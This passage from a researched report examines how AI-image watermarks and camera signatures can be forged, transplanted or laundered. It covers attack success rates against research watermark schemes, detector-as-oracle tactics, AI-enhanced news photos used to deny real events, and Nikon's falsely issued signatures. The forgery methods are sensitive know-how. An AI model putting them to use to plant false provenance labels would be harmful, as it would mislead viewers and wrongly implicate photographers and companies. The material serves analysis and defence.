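| TrustMark | 61% | 61% |

Whether matching 83% of the bits is enough for a forgery to pass depends on the length of the message and the detector's threshold. MBRS hides 256 bits, so 83% is about 212. If each bit of an unmarked picture matched by chance, like a coin toss, only about one unmarked picture in a million would match 166 or more, so the average forgery would pass easily. TrustMark, a watermark from Adobe, hides 100 bits, and the average forgery matches 61. Under the same assumption, an unmarked picture would match at least that many nearly 2% of the time. A detector that allows one false alarm per thousand would require 66, so the average forgery would fail. Gowal and colleagues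 caution that real bits don't behave like fair coins, so operators have to set thresholds from test pictures. That could change the result for a borderline case, but the MBRS forgeries are far above the threshold.

TrustMark resisted both methods, possibly because its embedder and decoder both depend heavily on the picture. Souček and colleagues therefore advise companies to train decoders to reject marks from a different picture. Their comparison is more credible because their own employer's scheme did worse than Adobe's. Their method applies only to watermarks added to a finished picture, and it may blur fine texture such as the surface of water, which could give a forensic examiner a clue.

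Diffusion models, the common type of image generator, refine noise into a picture, and some watermarks are hidden in the starting noise. In *Optimization-Free Universal Watermark Forgery with Regenerative Diffusion Models*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) transferred such marks to real photographs of scenes and faces. The forger had one marked picture and publicly available image models, and knew only that the target generator was a diffusion model. With marks from one popular generator and a scheme called Gaussian Shading, the detector found the mark on at least 99% of the forged pictures, whichever image model the forger used. The forgeries were up to 50 times faster to make than with earlier methods, and the researchers concluded that people with no expertise in forgery could make them.

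In the same tests, the hidden message identified the wrong person at least 99% of the time. Gaussian Shading can record which customer generated a picture. If Alice generates a picture of a cat and posts it, a forger can transfer its mark to someone's profile photograph, and the detector will attribute both to Alice. The forger may have nothing against Alice and just need a marked picture.

Later work confirms that these older schemes are weak. *PP-Mark* (2026) tested forgeries on 100 pairs of pictures, again giving the forger a single marked picture. Detectors set to a 1% false-alarm rate accepted 92–97% of forgeries of the Tree-Ring scheme and all forgeries of Gaussian Shading. Wang and colleagues tested two newer, undetectable schemes. When the forger used the company's own image model, the detectors accepted 92–97% of new pictures generated with a copied mark and 98–100% of existing photographs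 with a copied mark added. When the forger had only an older model, the detectors accepted 69–87% of the new pictures and at least 98% of the photographs.

The lower figure for new pictures fits a theoretical result in *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026). A forger without a copy of the model can recover the hidden noise only imperfectly, and even a skilled forger can't reduce the error below a certain minimum. In principle, a defender can look for that error. But it evidently doesn't protect photographs, and if a company publishes its model or has it stolen, forgers have a nearly exact copy to work with.

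All of these are research schemes. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how often forgery succeeds against a watermark that a large company has deployed. In April 2026 a software developer claimed to have reverse-engineered Google's SynthID and to be able to strip its watermark or insert it into other works. Weatherbed judged the claim "kind of, but not really" true in a report for The Verge, *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered*. Google denied the claim, but the statement quoted in AIChief's *Google's AI Watermark System Cracked* is about removing watermarks, not inserting them.

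According to Gowal and colleagues, Google trained SynthID to make each mark depend on the picture, so that a mark copied from one picture is less likely to work on another. They also say that perfect security is impossible and that their main goal is to make outside attacks too expensive to carry out at scale. That protects a platform against thousands of forgeries better than it protects one photographer, because a rival needs only one forged picture and may be willing to spend a week on it.

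### Robust marks are easier to misuse

Zhou and colleagues, like Fritz, find that a more robust mark is easier to misuse because it survives more changes to the picture, including some that alter what the picture means.

A watermark can mislead without being transplanted to another picture. Suppose a company's generator makes a picture of a man holding an umbrella, and somebody repaints the umbrella as a rifle. A watermark strong enough to survive cropping and compression will probably survive the repainting of one small area. The detector will then link the company to a picture of a gunman that its system might have refused to make.

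The company can't solve this by making the mark more fragile. Repainting the umbrella reverses the picture's meaning but changes fewer pixels than a screenshot, which may slightly alter almost all of them without affecting the meaning. A mark that broke after the repainting would probably break after the screenshot too, and most honest copies would lose their label. To tell the two changes apart, a detector needs to measure what the picture shows as well as how much it has changed.

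Wang and colleagues tested two detectors that look for errors forgers leave behind instead of examining what the picture shows. On a standard test set of everyday photo captions, one detector flagged only 20–24% of new pictures that a forger had made with the company's own model. It also wrongly flagged 97–98% of genuine marked pictures after they were blurred. The other raised few false alarms but missed about four in five forgeries.

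### Tying the mark to the picture

A company can also tie the mark to what the picture shows. In MetaSeal, a program summarises the picture's content, signs the summary with a private key, and hides the signature in the picture as a pattern similar to a QR code. Anyone with the public key can extract the signature and check that it matches the picture. If a forger moves the pattern to a picture of something else, the signature won't match.

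Wang and colleagues' system, Tripwire-WM, adds a hidden description to an existing watermark. If the watermark is present but the description doesn't match the picture, the detector reports the picture as forged. Most earlier defences only reject such a picture, so it looks like one that never had a mark, and the company that owns the watermark doesn't learn that someone is copying its marks. With a forgery report, the company can change its keys or warn platforms. If a picture has lost too much detail to check, Tripwire-WM returns "unverified" and doesn't alert the company.

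The table shows the share of pictures that the detector accepted as genuine. The test set and base watermark are the same as those just discussed, or closely related to them. The forger had the company's own model. SemBind is an earlier defence that also links the watermark to the picture's content.

| Defence | Genuine marked pictures | New pictures with a copied mark | Existing photographs with a copied mark |
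|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.9% | 100% |
| SemBind | 99.9% | 46.2% | 55.0% |
| Tripwire-WM | 99.0% | 1.8% | 0% |

These figures are for the base watermark on which both defences did worse. The last column covers 100 photographs. On a second, less familiar set of prompts, Tripwire-WM accepted 10–13% of new pictures with a copied mark. It accepted about 4% when the prompts for the new and original pictures were least alike and 24–27% when they were most alike. This limits its value in a dispute, because a forger who wants to blame a company for a street scene can copy the mark from a harmless street scene that the company's model generated.

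An alert doesn't prove forgery either. On the same test set with the other base watermark, Tripwire-WM wrongly flagged 0.4% of genuine pictures and correctly flagged 94% of new forgeries. At those rates, a company that checks 100,000 genuine marked pictures and 100 forgeries would get about 400 false alerts and 94 correct ones, so about one alert in five would be correct.

Tying a mark to content has other drawbacks. Tripwire-WM has to put the description in the starting noise before the picture exists, so it generates a draft, describes it, and then generates the final picture. A service that makes a million pictures a day would have to generate about two million. Tripwire-WM also depends on keeping the program that writes the descriptions secret, and that secrecy doesn't have the mathematical guarantee that protects the watermark's key.

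MetaSeal must hide much more data than an ordinary watermark, because a useful signature is long and a checker must recover it exactly. Zhou and colleagues report that MetaSeal has 88 times the capacity of the methods they compared it with, but they claim it resists ordinary processing such as compression only "to a certain extent". A company that adopted such a mark would therefore protect people from false attribution but would lose some true labels as pictures circulated.

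Neither design can stop a rival from running a real photograph through an AI editor, which issues a genuine mark for that picture.

### How public detectors help forgers

A public detector lets a forger test each transplant attempt and publish only one that passes, instead of guessing whether it worked. Suppose each attempt independently has a 10% chance of passing, close to Tripwire-WM's rate on the harder prompts. A forger who can test 20 attempts then has an 88% chance of finding at least one that passes, compared with 10% for a single untested attempt.

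Wang and colleagues assume that the forger can't query the detector, but the European code requires free public detectors, which a forger can query. The code recommends query limits, and recording queries might reveal someone who submits 20 versions of one photograph. Both measures work less well against a forger with several accounts or a lot of time.

According to Gowal and colleagues, false marks matter more relative to removed ones as a company opens its watermarking system. If the models themselves are public, marks are so easy to remove that defending against removal matters less. They also point out that a company can update its detector at any time but can't change the marks in pictures it has already released. If someone learns to copy an old version of the mark, the company must either keep accepting that version despite its known weakness or stop recognising billions of its own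 pictures.

Public checking is safer when the checker contains no secret. Publishing MetaSeal's public key doesn't let anyone sign with the private one. *PP-Mark* describes another publicly verifiable design, whose detector accepted at most 1% of forged pictures, the rate at which it accepts clean pictures by mistake. If the same secret key both embeds and detects a mark, anyone who runs the detector could also add the mark. Zhou and colleagues count dishonest verifiers among the likely forgers for this reason. A company that gives its key to an outside checking service therefore has to trust that service not to forge the mark.

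Despite these risks, a public detector can help people whom a false mark would harm. A photographer, for example, can get a signed result before selling a picture, rather than first learning of a mark when someone accuses them.

### Few documented cases

Visible marks are much easier to fake. Roboin Blog's *OpenAI removes watermarks from Sora-generated videos* (2025) reported that people could get tools for adding the logo of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to ordinary videos, which could make real footage look AI-made. It also reported that Sora had stopped putting the logo on some of its own videos without OpenAI announcing the change. Both the presence and the absence of the logo were therefore becoming weaker evidence of whether a video was AI-made.

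Fact-checkers already consider that an AI label may be false. In June 2025 Annie Lab (2025), a fact-checking project at the University of Hong Kong, examined a popular video bearing the logo of Google's Veo generator. It warned that somebody could have added the logo to authentic footage, and it confirmed the video's origin only after Google's image search identified it as made with Google AI. A viewer who sees the logo while scrolling is unlikely to run that search.

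These sources show that people can plant AI marks, but they include no confirmed case in which a planted mark discredited a true recording or cost a rival money. This is some evidence that opponents won't plant liability labels, or at least won't do so often. The evidence is limited because a successful plant looks the same as a correct detection, and the victim may be unable to prove otherwise. It is also limited because the laws and public checkers that make a false mark valuable are recent. Neither point shows that there are many hidden cases.

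Accusations without evidence may explain more false AI labels than planted watermarks do. Suppose a rival for a €2,000 commission has a 10% chance of winning it by saying "that looks like AI" about a competitor's work. The accusation is worth €200 and costs nothing. Planting a watermark raises the chance to 20%, which is worth €400, but it costs €50 in effort and carries a 1% risk of a €10,000 penalty. That leaves €250, only €50 more than the accusation. If the accusation alone worked 15% of the time, it would be worth €300 and planting a watermark would make no sense. Planted watermarks should therefore appear mainly where an accusation without evidence fails, such as in a formal complaint to a platform or in court.

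A detector may also mistakenly find an AI mark in a real photograph, though current evidence suggests this is rare. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports that OpenAI's SynthID checker flagged none of 200 real pictures, but a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of around 1.5%. The checker also found the mark in only 36 of 200 pictures from OpenAI's generator, mostly because OpenAI was still introducing the watermark when people made the pictures.

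As accidental errors become rarer, deliberate ones make up more of the remaining false marks. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one in a million unmarked photographs, and platforms check ten million photographs, 40 of which carry marks planted by opponents. The detector would flag about ten photographs by accident and up to 40 because of planted marks. An accuser could truthfully quote the one-in-a-million error rate, although it doesn't count the planted marks, which could be four out of five of the false ones.

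A chatbot that reports a detector's result can make mistakes. In July 2026 the fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) found that Google's Gemini chatbot had missed a SynthID mark in a video after the user had checked an unmarked picture in the same chat. Lead Stories suspected that Gemini was confusing the two results and recommended a fresh chat for each item. If the reverse can also happen, an authentic photograph checked after an AI picture could be reported as AI-made. Google also says that Gemini combines the watermark check with "its own reasoning", so a screenshot of the chatbot's answer is weaker evidence than the detector's own output.

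### When a company's mark appears on harmful content

If a harmful picture contains a company's watermark, the company's system may have made it, someone may have altered a harmless picture the system made, or someone may have copied the watermark onto a picture the system didn't make. The watermark alone doesn't show which of these happened, so the company has to rely on its records.

OpenAI keeps such records for its video generator, Sora. No Film School's *Sora 2's Watermark Can Be Removed* quotes the company as saying that its internal image and audio search can trace videos back to Sora. OpenAI told Full Fact, a British fact-checker, that it had investigated a misleading video and banned the user who created it. This is good evidence that Sora made the video, since OpenAI would have preferred to deny it.

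It is harder for a company to prove that its system didn't make a picture. Suppose a search finds 95% of the company's own pictures, even after editing, and 99 out of 100 pictures with its mark are its own. If the search doesn't find a marked picture, the odds that the company made it fall from 99:1 to about 5:1, so an outsider would still be right to suspect the company. Failing to find the picture is persuasive evidence only if the search misses almost nothing or transplanted marks are already known to be common.

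Gowal and colleagues suggest counting a picture as the company's only if it has the right hidden message and also matches a stored fingerprint. This would defeat a forger who simply copied the message onto an unrelated photograph. But storing fingerprints costs money, and false matches become more frequent as the database grows, so companies would keep each fingerprint only for a limited time. A forger could then copy the message from a picture whose fingerprint had expired, and a company that insisted on a match would also reject its own older pictures.

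A company's best defence is to produce the picture from which the forger took the mark. Under Tripwire-WM, each picture has its own number, which the detector can often recover from a forgery. If the company has kept a record of that number, it can show the source picture, perhaps a cat on a sofa, next to the violent photograph that now has the same mark. Publishing the comparison may expose a customer who only posted a picture of a cat, and banning that customer would punish the wrong person. But the customer could also be the forger, and the mark doesn't show whether they are.

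Because research has shown that marks can be forged, a user who generated an illegal picture can claim that somebody transplanted the mark, and a company whose filters failed can claim the same. Outsiders usually can't check, because the company controls both the detector and the records. A signature tied to the picture, which anyone can verify, would protect a company from blame for pictures it never made, but it would also stop the company from disowning its own. Companies that expect more trouble from their own output than from forgers therefore have little reason to adopt such a signature.

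## Authentic media that has passed through an AI tool

When a detector reports AI involvement in laundered media, it is correct, because an AI tool did process the file, whereas a transplanted watermark makes it report AI involvement that never happened. The mistake with laundered media is to conclude that the event in the picture never took place. Suppose a genuine photograph shows a factory's waste pipe. The factory's owner uses an AI editor to remove a leaf from the image, circulates the edited copy and points to its AI label to suggest the scene is fake. The label is true and the owner hasn't forged or copied anything, so neither a stronger signature nor a watermark tied to the picture's content would expose the deception.

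### A trivial edit and an accurate label

Young and colleagues call this attack "Authentic Faked as AI". They compare what two checking tools would show for the same trivially edited photograph. One finds both the watermark and the manifest, and displays a thumbnail of the original and the edited region, so a viewer can judge whether the edit matters. The other reads only the watermark and reports that the photograph is AI-generated or AI-modified, so the viewer has to guess how much AI changed.

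The researchers therefore ask verification sites to show where edits were made and, when possible, thumbnails of the pictures given to the AI tool. Social media feeds have little room for such detail, so the researchers also ask platforms to let users download the full manifest. They left the question of how viewers respond to such displays for later studies, and Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* says only that the displays could reduce confusion. Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn and runs the AI assistant Copilot, made no binding commitment to follow its own recommendations, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*.

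Both remedies depend on the manifest. If a platform strips it and the watermark survives, a public watermark checker will give the bare answer that Young and colleagues warn about. The thumbnail shows what the editor received, so someone who started with an AI-made picture would get an equally convincing "original". Unless the original has its own trustworthy camera signature, the thumbnail can establish only what the tool changed.

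### How detectors judge rebuilt photographs

Many people check pictures with software that looks for statistical traces of AI and needs no label. Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of image generators, contains an autoencoder, which compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. Every picture the generator makes goes through the rebuilding half, which leaves faint traces. A camera photograph passed through the autoencoder looks almost unchanged but has similar traces.

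Mandelli, Bestagini and Tubaro (2024), in *When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content*, ran about 1,000 photographs of faces through four versions of Stable Diffusion. They then tested the copies on a detector they had trained to tell real faces from synthetic ones. Its training data included no photographs processed this way, and it scored the great majority of the copies as synthetic.

They also trained another detector to separate laundered photographs from wholly synthetic pictures. It recognised 94.8% of the laundered photographs and mistook 2.9% of the synthetic pictures for laundered ones. A verdict of "real photograph, rebuilt by AI" would help a photographer under suspicion, but it would often be wrong where laundered photographs are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pictures that a first check has flagged as synthetic are laundered photographs. The second detector would find 47 of them and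 mistake about 28 synthetic pictures for laundered ones, so its verdict would be right 63% of the time. Halving a picture's size, as a platform might, reduces the share of laundered photographs it recognises to 62%, so it would miss 19 of the 50.

Laundering also makes it harder to identify which camera model took a picture. Photographs from the same model share small flaws that investigators can use to identify it, and software that Mandelli and colleagues tested on 28 models chose the right one 96% of the time. After laundering, its accuracy fell to between 39% and 57%, depending on the version of Stable Diffusion. The software still provided a useful lead, since a random guess among 28 models would be right less than 4% of the time, although the researchers liken some of these results to random guessing.

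A small edit can leave traces across a whole picture because many AI editors rebuild the entire image even when the user changes only one corner. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) reports that one older detector flagged 91% of real photographs as fake after they were passed through an autoencoder and not otherwise edited.

Some detectors make this error by design. In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) trained a detector only on real photographs and autoencoder copies of them, and it slightly outperformed one trained on 162,000 generated images. It learned to recognise autoencoder reconstruction, so nothing in its training would help it distinguish a reconstructed photograph of a real event from an invented scene. Mildly blurring a picture, or resizing and resaving it, lowered the detector's performance by 19 to 27 percentage points.

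Newer detectors are harder to mislead. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, tested one built on DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision model. It correctly recognised 97.9% of untouched photographs as real, and 95.5% after they had gone through a Stable Diffusion autoencoder. In 1,000 photographs, false flags would rise from 21 to 45. But when a diffusion model partly regenerated a photograph, the detector scored it as synthetic, although the scene was unchanged. AI tools that sharpen or enlarge photographs also generate new detail, so they are closer to partial regeneration than to the autoencoder, and the 95.5% figure may not apply to them.

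A detector may also label enhanced photographs as AI because its makers intend it to. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-made or AI-edited pictures that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs. Its AI category includes enhanced photographs of real scenes, and its instructions to general-purpose AI models told them to count enhancement as AI. Even a detector that scored perfectly on this test could therefore not establish whether a pictured event took place. The detectors also flagged between 1.4% and 49.5% of the genuine photographs, so a photographer who used no AI can also be accused of using it.

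### Enhanced news photographs

In several prominent cases since late 2025, somebody seems to have used an AI tool to try to improve a poor picture. On 28 December 2025, a protester in Tehran was filmed from a tall building as he or she sat in the street in front of armed security forces on motorcycles. Two days later, The New Arab's *Video of protester defying police in Iran goes viral* (2025) reported that observers were comparing the scene to the "Tank Man" photograph from Tiananmen Square. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS described what followed in On the Media's radio interview *An Internet Blackout Hides A Regime's Excesses*. An unknown person tidied a blurry frame of the video with a generative AI tool, which merged two of the officers into one. The Israeli state's Persian-language account shared the altered frame, and people then dismissed the episode as an Israeli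 conspiracy. The original video was already circulating, but anyone who wanted to deny the protest could point to the merged officers.

An Israeli Foreign Ministry account posted another altered frame, taken from a genuine video of protesters in Hamadan. Misbar (2026), a fact-checking site, noticed irregular faces and gibberish on the police vests, then traced the picture to the original video. The ministry had an obvious interest in making the protests look dramatic, but not in making them look invented.

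On 21 April 2026 President Trump posted a collage of the faces of eight Iranian women detained or missing after the protests of January 2026, and asked Iran to release them. Alimardani (2026), in *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic*, judged by eye, from the smoothed skin and stylised black backgrounds, that somebody had retouched real photographs with AI. According to Payne (2026), in *Fact Check*, an X user mocked Trump the next day for begging Iran not to execute "8 AI-generated women". Iran Human Rights, a group in Oslo, told Payne that the women were real and that one of them, Bita Hemmati, had been sentenced to death.

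The person who posted the collage wanted people to believe the women were real, so the retouching was probably not an attempt to discredit them. The collage came with the false claim that Iran was about to hang all eight, which also damaged its credibility. Iran's judiciary used that error to call the post "fake news" and said that none of the women faced more than prison, although Hemmati had been sentenced to death days earlier. Iranian embassy accounts used the pictures, and The Mary Sue quotes one as writing, "Hurray, Trump saved 8 AI-generated people."

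Enhancement can also add a false detail that people believe. In January 2026 federal immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, who was holding a phone. Somebody used AI to sharpen a grainy video frame of the encounter, and some users thought they saw a weapon in his hand, AFP reported in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The forensic expert Hany Farid identified the picture as an enhanced version of a real frame, according to Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online*. A genuine video then emerged that showed Pretti kicking a light off a federal vehicle 11 days before his death. Fstoppers' *Photojournalism Can't Fight AI Disinformation Alone* reports that many users called it AI-generated without any basis. Fstoppers blames the earlier fakes for this distrust, which is plausible, though some of those users may have disliked what the video showed.

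People can also mistake flaws in an enlarged copy of a photograph for flaws in the original. After the hoax picture of Mitch McConnell, the senator's office released a genuine photograph of him holding a newspaper on 12 July 2026. An X user posted a purported close-up of the newspaper with sharp but garbled text. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that zooming in on the real photograph produces only larger, blurry text, and that the newspaper's layout matches that day's sports section of *The Washington Post*. Several forensic experts told PolitiFact they had found no evidence of AI generation in the original.

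Nobody has shown that the people who altered these pictures meant to discredit them. The closest match to Microsoft's scenario is an older case described in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026). In April 2024, unknown people used AI to alter a photograph of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza, leaving him with what looked like a third leg. People then circulated it as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. An investigator found the original, but the altered version kept circulating. Even here the motive is uncertain, because AI tools sometimes add limbs by mistake, and the people who used the picture as proof may not have made it.

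A Tehran case from December 2025 has better evidence of intent but no confirmed use of AI. An account claiming links to an exiled opposition group posted protest footage with apparently dubbed chants in favour of the former monarchy, alongside the undubbed original. In the radio interview, Alimardani said that no earlier copy of the dubbed version had turned up, and concluded that the account had made both the fake and the accusation of fakery. Pro-government accounts spread the accusation, and some viewers decided that genuine chants for the former crown prince were probably fake too.

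### Calling real evidence fake

The liar's dividend is the gain from dismissing true evidence as fake, and it doesn't require anyone to alter a picture. Alimardani and Rigot describe the aftermath of American strikes that hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, most of them schoolchildren. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of the freshly dug graves, some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed it was authentic. Iran's government has itself often dismissed evidence of its own violence as fabricated.

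Heavy editing makes it easier to deny that a photograph is authentic. The photojournalist Erfan Kouchari heavily edited his pictures of the victims of a strike on Tehran on 1 March 2026, though nobody has established that he used AI. An X user then posted "heatmaps" that supposedly showed the pictures were AI-made. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) cites a specialist who says the heatmaps themselves looked AI-generated. Kouchari published his originals next to the edited versions, and the post got 615 likes before he deleted it. A second photographer recorded the same scene from another position seconds after Kouchari, which is stronger evidence about whether the scene was real than either the heatmaps or Kouchari's comparison.

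Denials can reach a large audience. Later that month, an X account posted a supposed forensic analysis of a *New York Times* photograph of a Tehran crowd, and the thread got more than 600,000 views. The account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, not the original file. View counts don't measure how many people believed a denial, and some viewers of any wartime picture will already have decided what to think.

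An AI-enhanced copy makes the condition V > c + qF easy for an opponent to meet. Someone else has already made the copy, so c is close to zero, and quoting its accurate AI label breaks no rule, so q is also close to zero. An opponent gains from deliberately laundering a photograph only if no enhanced copy is already circulating. This may be one reason journalists have found many opportunistic denials but hardly any confirmed plots.

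As AI editing becomes ordinary, accurate labels will support such denials less, provided that people adjust how they read the labels. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 war pictures show real events and 1,000 are fabricated, and that 600 of the fabricated ones carry an AI mark. If people have put 2% of the real pictures through an AI tool that adds the mark, 180 real pictures carry it too, and 77% of marked pictures are fabricated. If people have put 20% of the real pictures through the tool, 1,800 carry the mark, and only 25% of marked pictures are fabricated. A viewer who still assumes that every marked picture is fake will then be wrong three times out of four.

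### How seeming synthetic changes legal exposure

Someone incriminated by a recording usually benefits if it seems synthetic, because a prosecutor or claimant must prove the event happened. The accused doesn't need to prove that AI made the recording and may only need to raise enough doubt. An AI mark on an enhanced copy can raise that doubt, especially if nobody can find the original file.

Laundering can also keep a case from starting. Mandelli and colleagues warn that investigators and content moderators who rely on detectors may mistake pictures of real abuse for synthetic ones and pay less attention to them, leaving the victim unprotected. Where the law also punishes synthetic abuse pictures, laundering a real one would not make possessing it lawful, but it might still stop the police from looking for a victim. Laundering also makes the camera harder to identify, which weakens one of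 the links between a picture and whoever took it.

Media that seems synthetic can also expose the person who shares it to penalties or labeling duties. Someone who sharpens real war footage with AI could lose income under X's rule on undisclosed AI videos, and a business in the EU might have to label a heavily altered photograph as a deep fake. A person who wants a recording to seem synthetic therefore has to weigh the benefit of weakening it as evidence against the duties they would take on, though someone facing a criminal charge would readily accept those duties.

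### Where repair ends and alteration begins

Two pictures from the Middle East war in March 2026 show why an AI watermark can't settle whether a picture is misleading. AFP's fact-checkers found Google's SynthID watermark in both. One showed an American pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet. The pilot seemed to have four fingers on each hand, but a video, satellite imagery and an earlier, blurry version of the picture indicated that the scene was genuine. The other showed an enormous fire near Erbil airport in Iraq, but the fire was far smaller in the original picture. Both watermarks were accurate and both events were real, but the second picture exaggerated how serious the event was.

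The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Yu and colleagues include a photograph that somebody submitted as evidence that a fire hazard had gone. AI had removed two parked vehicles and left the rest of the scene almost unchanged. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, describes a 1944 photograph, colourised with AI, of English schoolchildren praying before their morning milk. The tool altered some of the faces and redesigned the cups. Every part of the picture had changed, but it was still good evidence that the children prayed before their milk. It would be poor evidence of what a particular child looked like, and worse evidence of what the cups looked like.

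Whether an edit counts as repair depends on what the picture is used to prove. The European Commission's test, whether a change affects an item's meaning, style or intent, comes close to this, but the AI provider has to apply it before anyone knows what the dispute will be about. Using AI to sharpen a photograph of a flooded cellar may not affect an insurance claim for the flood, but it could produce a false serial number on a ruined boiler.

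AI can also alter a picture inside the camera. Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI*, show that the AI zoom on a modern phone can turn an R on a number plate into an A and an M into an N. The researchers, several of whom work for Samsung, also show a zoom that changes a person's gaze and teeth, and a low-light mode that makes a QR code unreadable. Keuper and Keuper (2025), in *Deepfakes*, argue that researchers need a new definition of a "real" image, because phones take more than 90% of photographs and compute them from several exposures and sensors. In their small test, one detector correctly identified as real every iPhone picture taken in good light, but only half of those taken in poor light, which the phone processes more heavily.

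Microsoft's remedies work best for local edits. A thumbnail of the original would reveal the two missing vehicles or the third leg, but it would probably be too small to show a changed letter on a number plate. If AI has sharpened the whole picture, a display of the edited areas would highlight everything. Masud and colleagues propose that the phone store about 180 kilobytes of extra data with each picture, from which a viewer could reconstruct approximately what it looked like before the AI step. That would help with a disputed number plate, but only if the data survive uploading, and it can't undo an enhancement that somebody makes later with another tool. For those pictures, the best protection is for the photographer to keep the original file.

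## Camera signatures on false images

A photographer who has kept the original file can answer a false accusation, but only if the accuser trusts that the photographer hasn't altered that file too. A camera signature should settle the matter, because a key inside the camera signs the picture before the owner can open it on a computer. It is the clearest example of a protection label, so we would expect people to try to forge it, move it to another picture or get it falsely issued. Since August 2025 a photographer and a security researcher, each trying to expose a weakness, have obtained genuine signatures for AI-made pictures, one from a Nikon camera and the other in the name of Google's camera app. Nobody appears to have documented a fraudster doing the same for profit, probably in part because few buyers yet pay for a signature.

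### Who pays for a signed photograph

News agencies have the most obvious use for camera signatures, since an agency that distributes a fake to hundreds of newspapers damages its reputation with all of them. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, Sony works with the Associated Press, Canon with Reuters and Nikon with Agence France-Presse. Nikon said its service was mainly for media organisations and creators whose work needs to be highly trustworthy. The partnerships are for developing and using the technology, and heise online mentions no agency that refuses unsigned pictures.

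Sony also supplies newsrooms with software that checks incoming pictures and videos for a camera signature. Sony's *Camera Verify Now Supports Video for External Sharing of Authenticity Information*, from March 2026, presents the software as a way to sort submissions without changing the rest of a newsroom's routine. If 3,000 pictures arrive on the night of an earthquake, an editor may see the signed ones first. Freelancers therefore have some reason to want a signature even if the agency still buys unsigned work.

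Insurers have more direct reasons to demand signatures, because they pay claims based on photographs. Ibrahim (2026), in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, argues that AI systems taking over decisions such as car accident claims should use only pictures whose authenticity somebody can verify. Ibrahim is a spokesman for Truepic, which sells image authentication, so he has an interest in the rule he proposes. He still has to argue for it, which suggests that insurers have not widely adopted it.

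Marketplaces have a similar problem, since a seller can use a generated picture to advertise a lens that doesn't exist. A marketplace that required signed pictures today would turn away most of its sellers, whose phones don't sign. Photo contests could require them more easily, because their entrants own good cameras, but World Press Photo, a photojournalism competition, has for years relied on asking photographers who reach the final rounds for their original camera files. In 2023 the artist Boris Eldagsen won a category prize at the Sony World Photography Awards with an AI-made picture, then declined the prize, explaining that he had wanted to find out whether competitions were prepared for such entries.

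Few buyers require signatures, but camera makers are offering them to more people. Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* reviews the main manufacturers' schemes as of 2 December 2026. The Phoblographer, a photography site, explains how Leica's approach differs from the others. Apple joined these manufacturers in September, when it announced its Reference Image feature.

| Maker | How the device signs | Position in December 2026 |
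|---|---|---|
| Sony | Paid licence on a compatible camera | Open to news organisations since 2023 and to individuals, for still pictures, since 2 December 2026 |
| Canon | Camera software | Open to news organisations since May 2026 |
| Leica | Dedicated chip in the camera | Built into several models |
| Nikon | Certificate downloaded from Nikon's online service | Suspended since September 2025 |
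| Google | Camera app on Pixel phones | Available |
| Apple | Signing of photo data at the moment of capture | Announced for the iPhone 18 Pro |
| Fujifilm, Panasonic | None yet | Support the standard but have released nothing |

Under Sony's scheme, for example, an honest photographer pays $24.99 a year for the signing licence. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* also offers web reports that a photographer can send to clients with finished work, on a basic plan that costs $7.99 a month. Together these cost about $121 a year, or $1.21 a picture for someone who sells 100 a year, so even a small premium for proven photographs would cover them.

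But a dishonest photographer can buy the same licence at the same price. McGurk and Khachaturov's condition for a credible "human-made" label, that a false claim has to cost more than the premium it earns, applies here too. Since honest photographers pay the fee as well, the extra cost of a false claim has to come from the difficulty of getting a fabricated picture signed and from the penalty for being caught.

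### The Nikon Z6III

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released a firmware update for its Z6III camera. The update added the Nikon Authenticity Service, which let owners load a certificate onto the camera and sign their photographs. Nikon called the function a beta, but any owner could register to use it.

Adam Horshack, a photographer who had two of these cameras and had turned on signing in only one, soon found a flaw. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported on 4 September that the signing camera would put a valid signature on a picture whose entire visible content came from the other camera. His test picture consisted of the words "Hacked by Horshack!", and the Content Authenticity Initiative's public checking tool accepted it. The signature was falsely issued, because Nikon's own software had used a genuine key to sign a false statement.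 Horshack had not broken the cryptography or stolen a key.

Nikon told PetaPixel that it was investigating, and by the next day it had suspended the service. In its notice, which appears in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025), Nikon promised an update once it had corrected the problem. According to heise online's *Photo news*, Nikon also switched off its online verification for all its cameras, not just the Z6III.

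Over the following weeks, Horshack got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reports that this was an exact digital copy of the AI image. It therefore had none of the glare or visible pixels that can give away a photograph of a screen.

Later in September, Nikon emailed the registered users to say it was invalidating every certificate it had issued. It wrote that the credentials on their existing pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". It apologised and promised to announce on its Imaging Cloud website when the service would resume, as Digital Camera World also reported.

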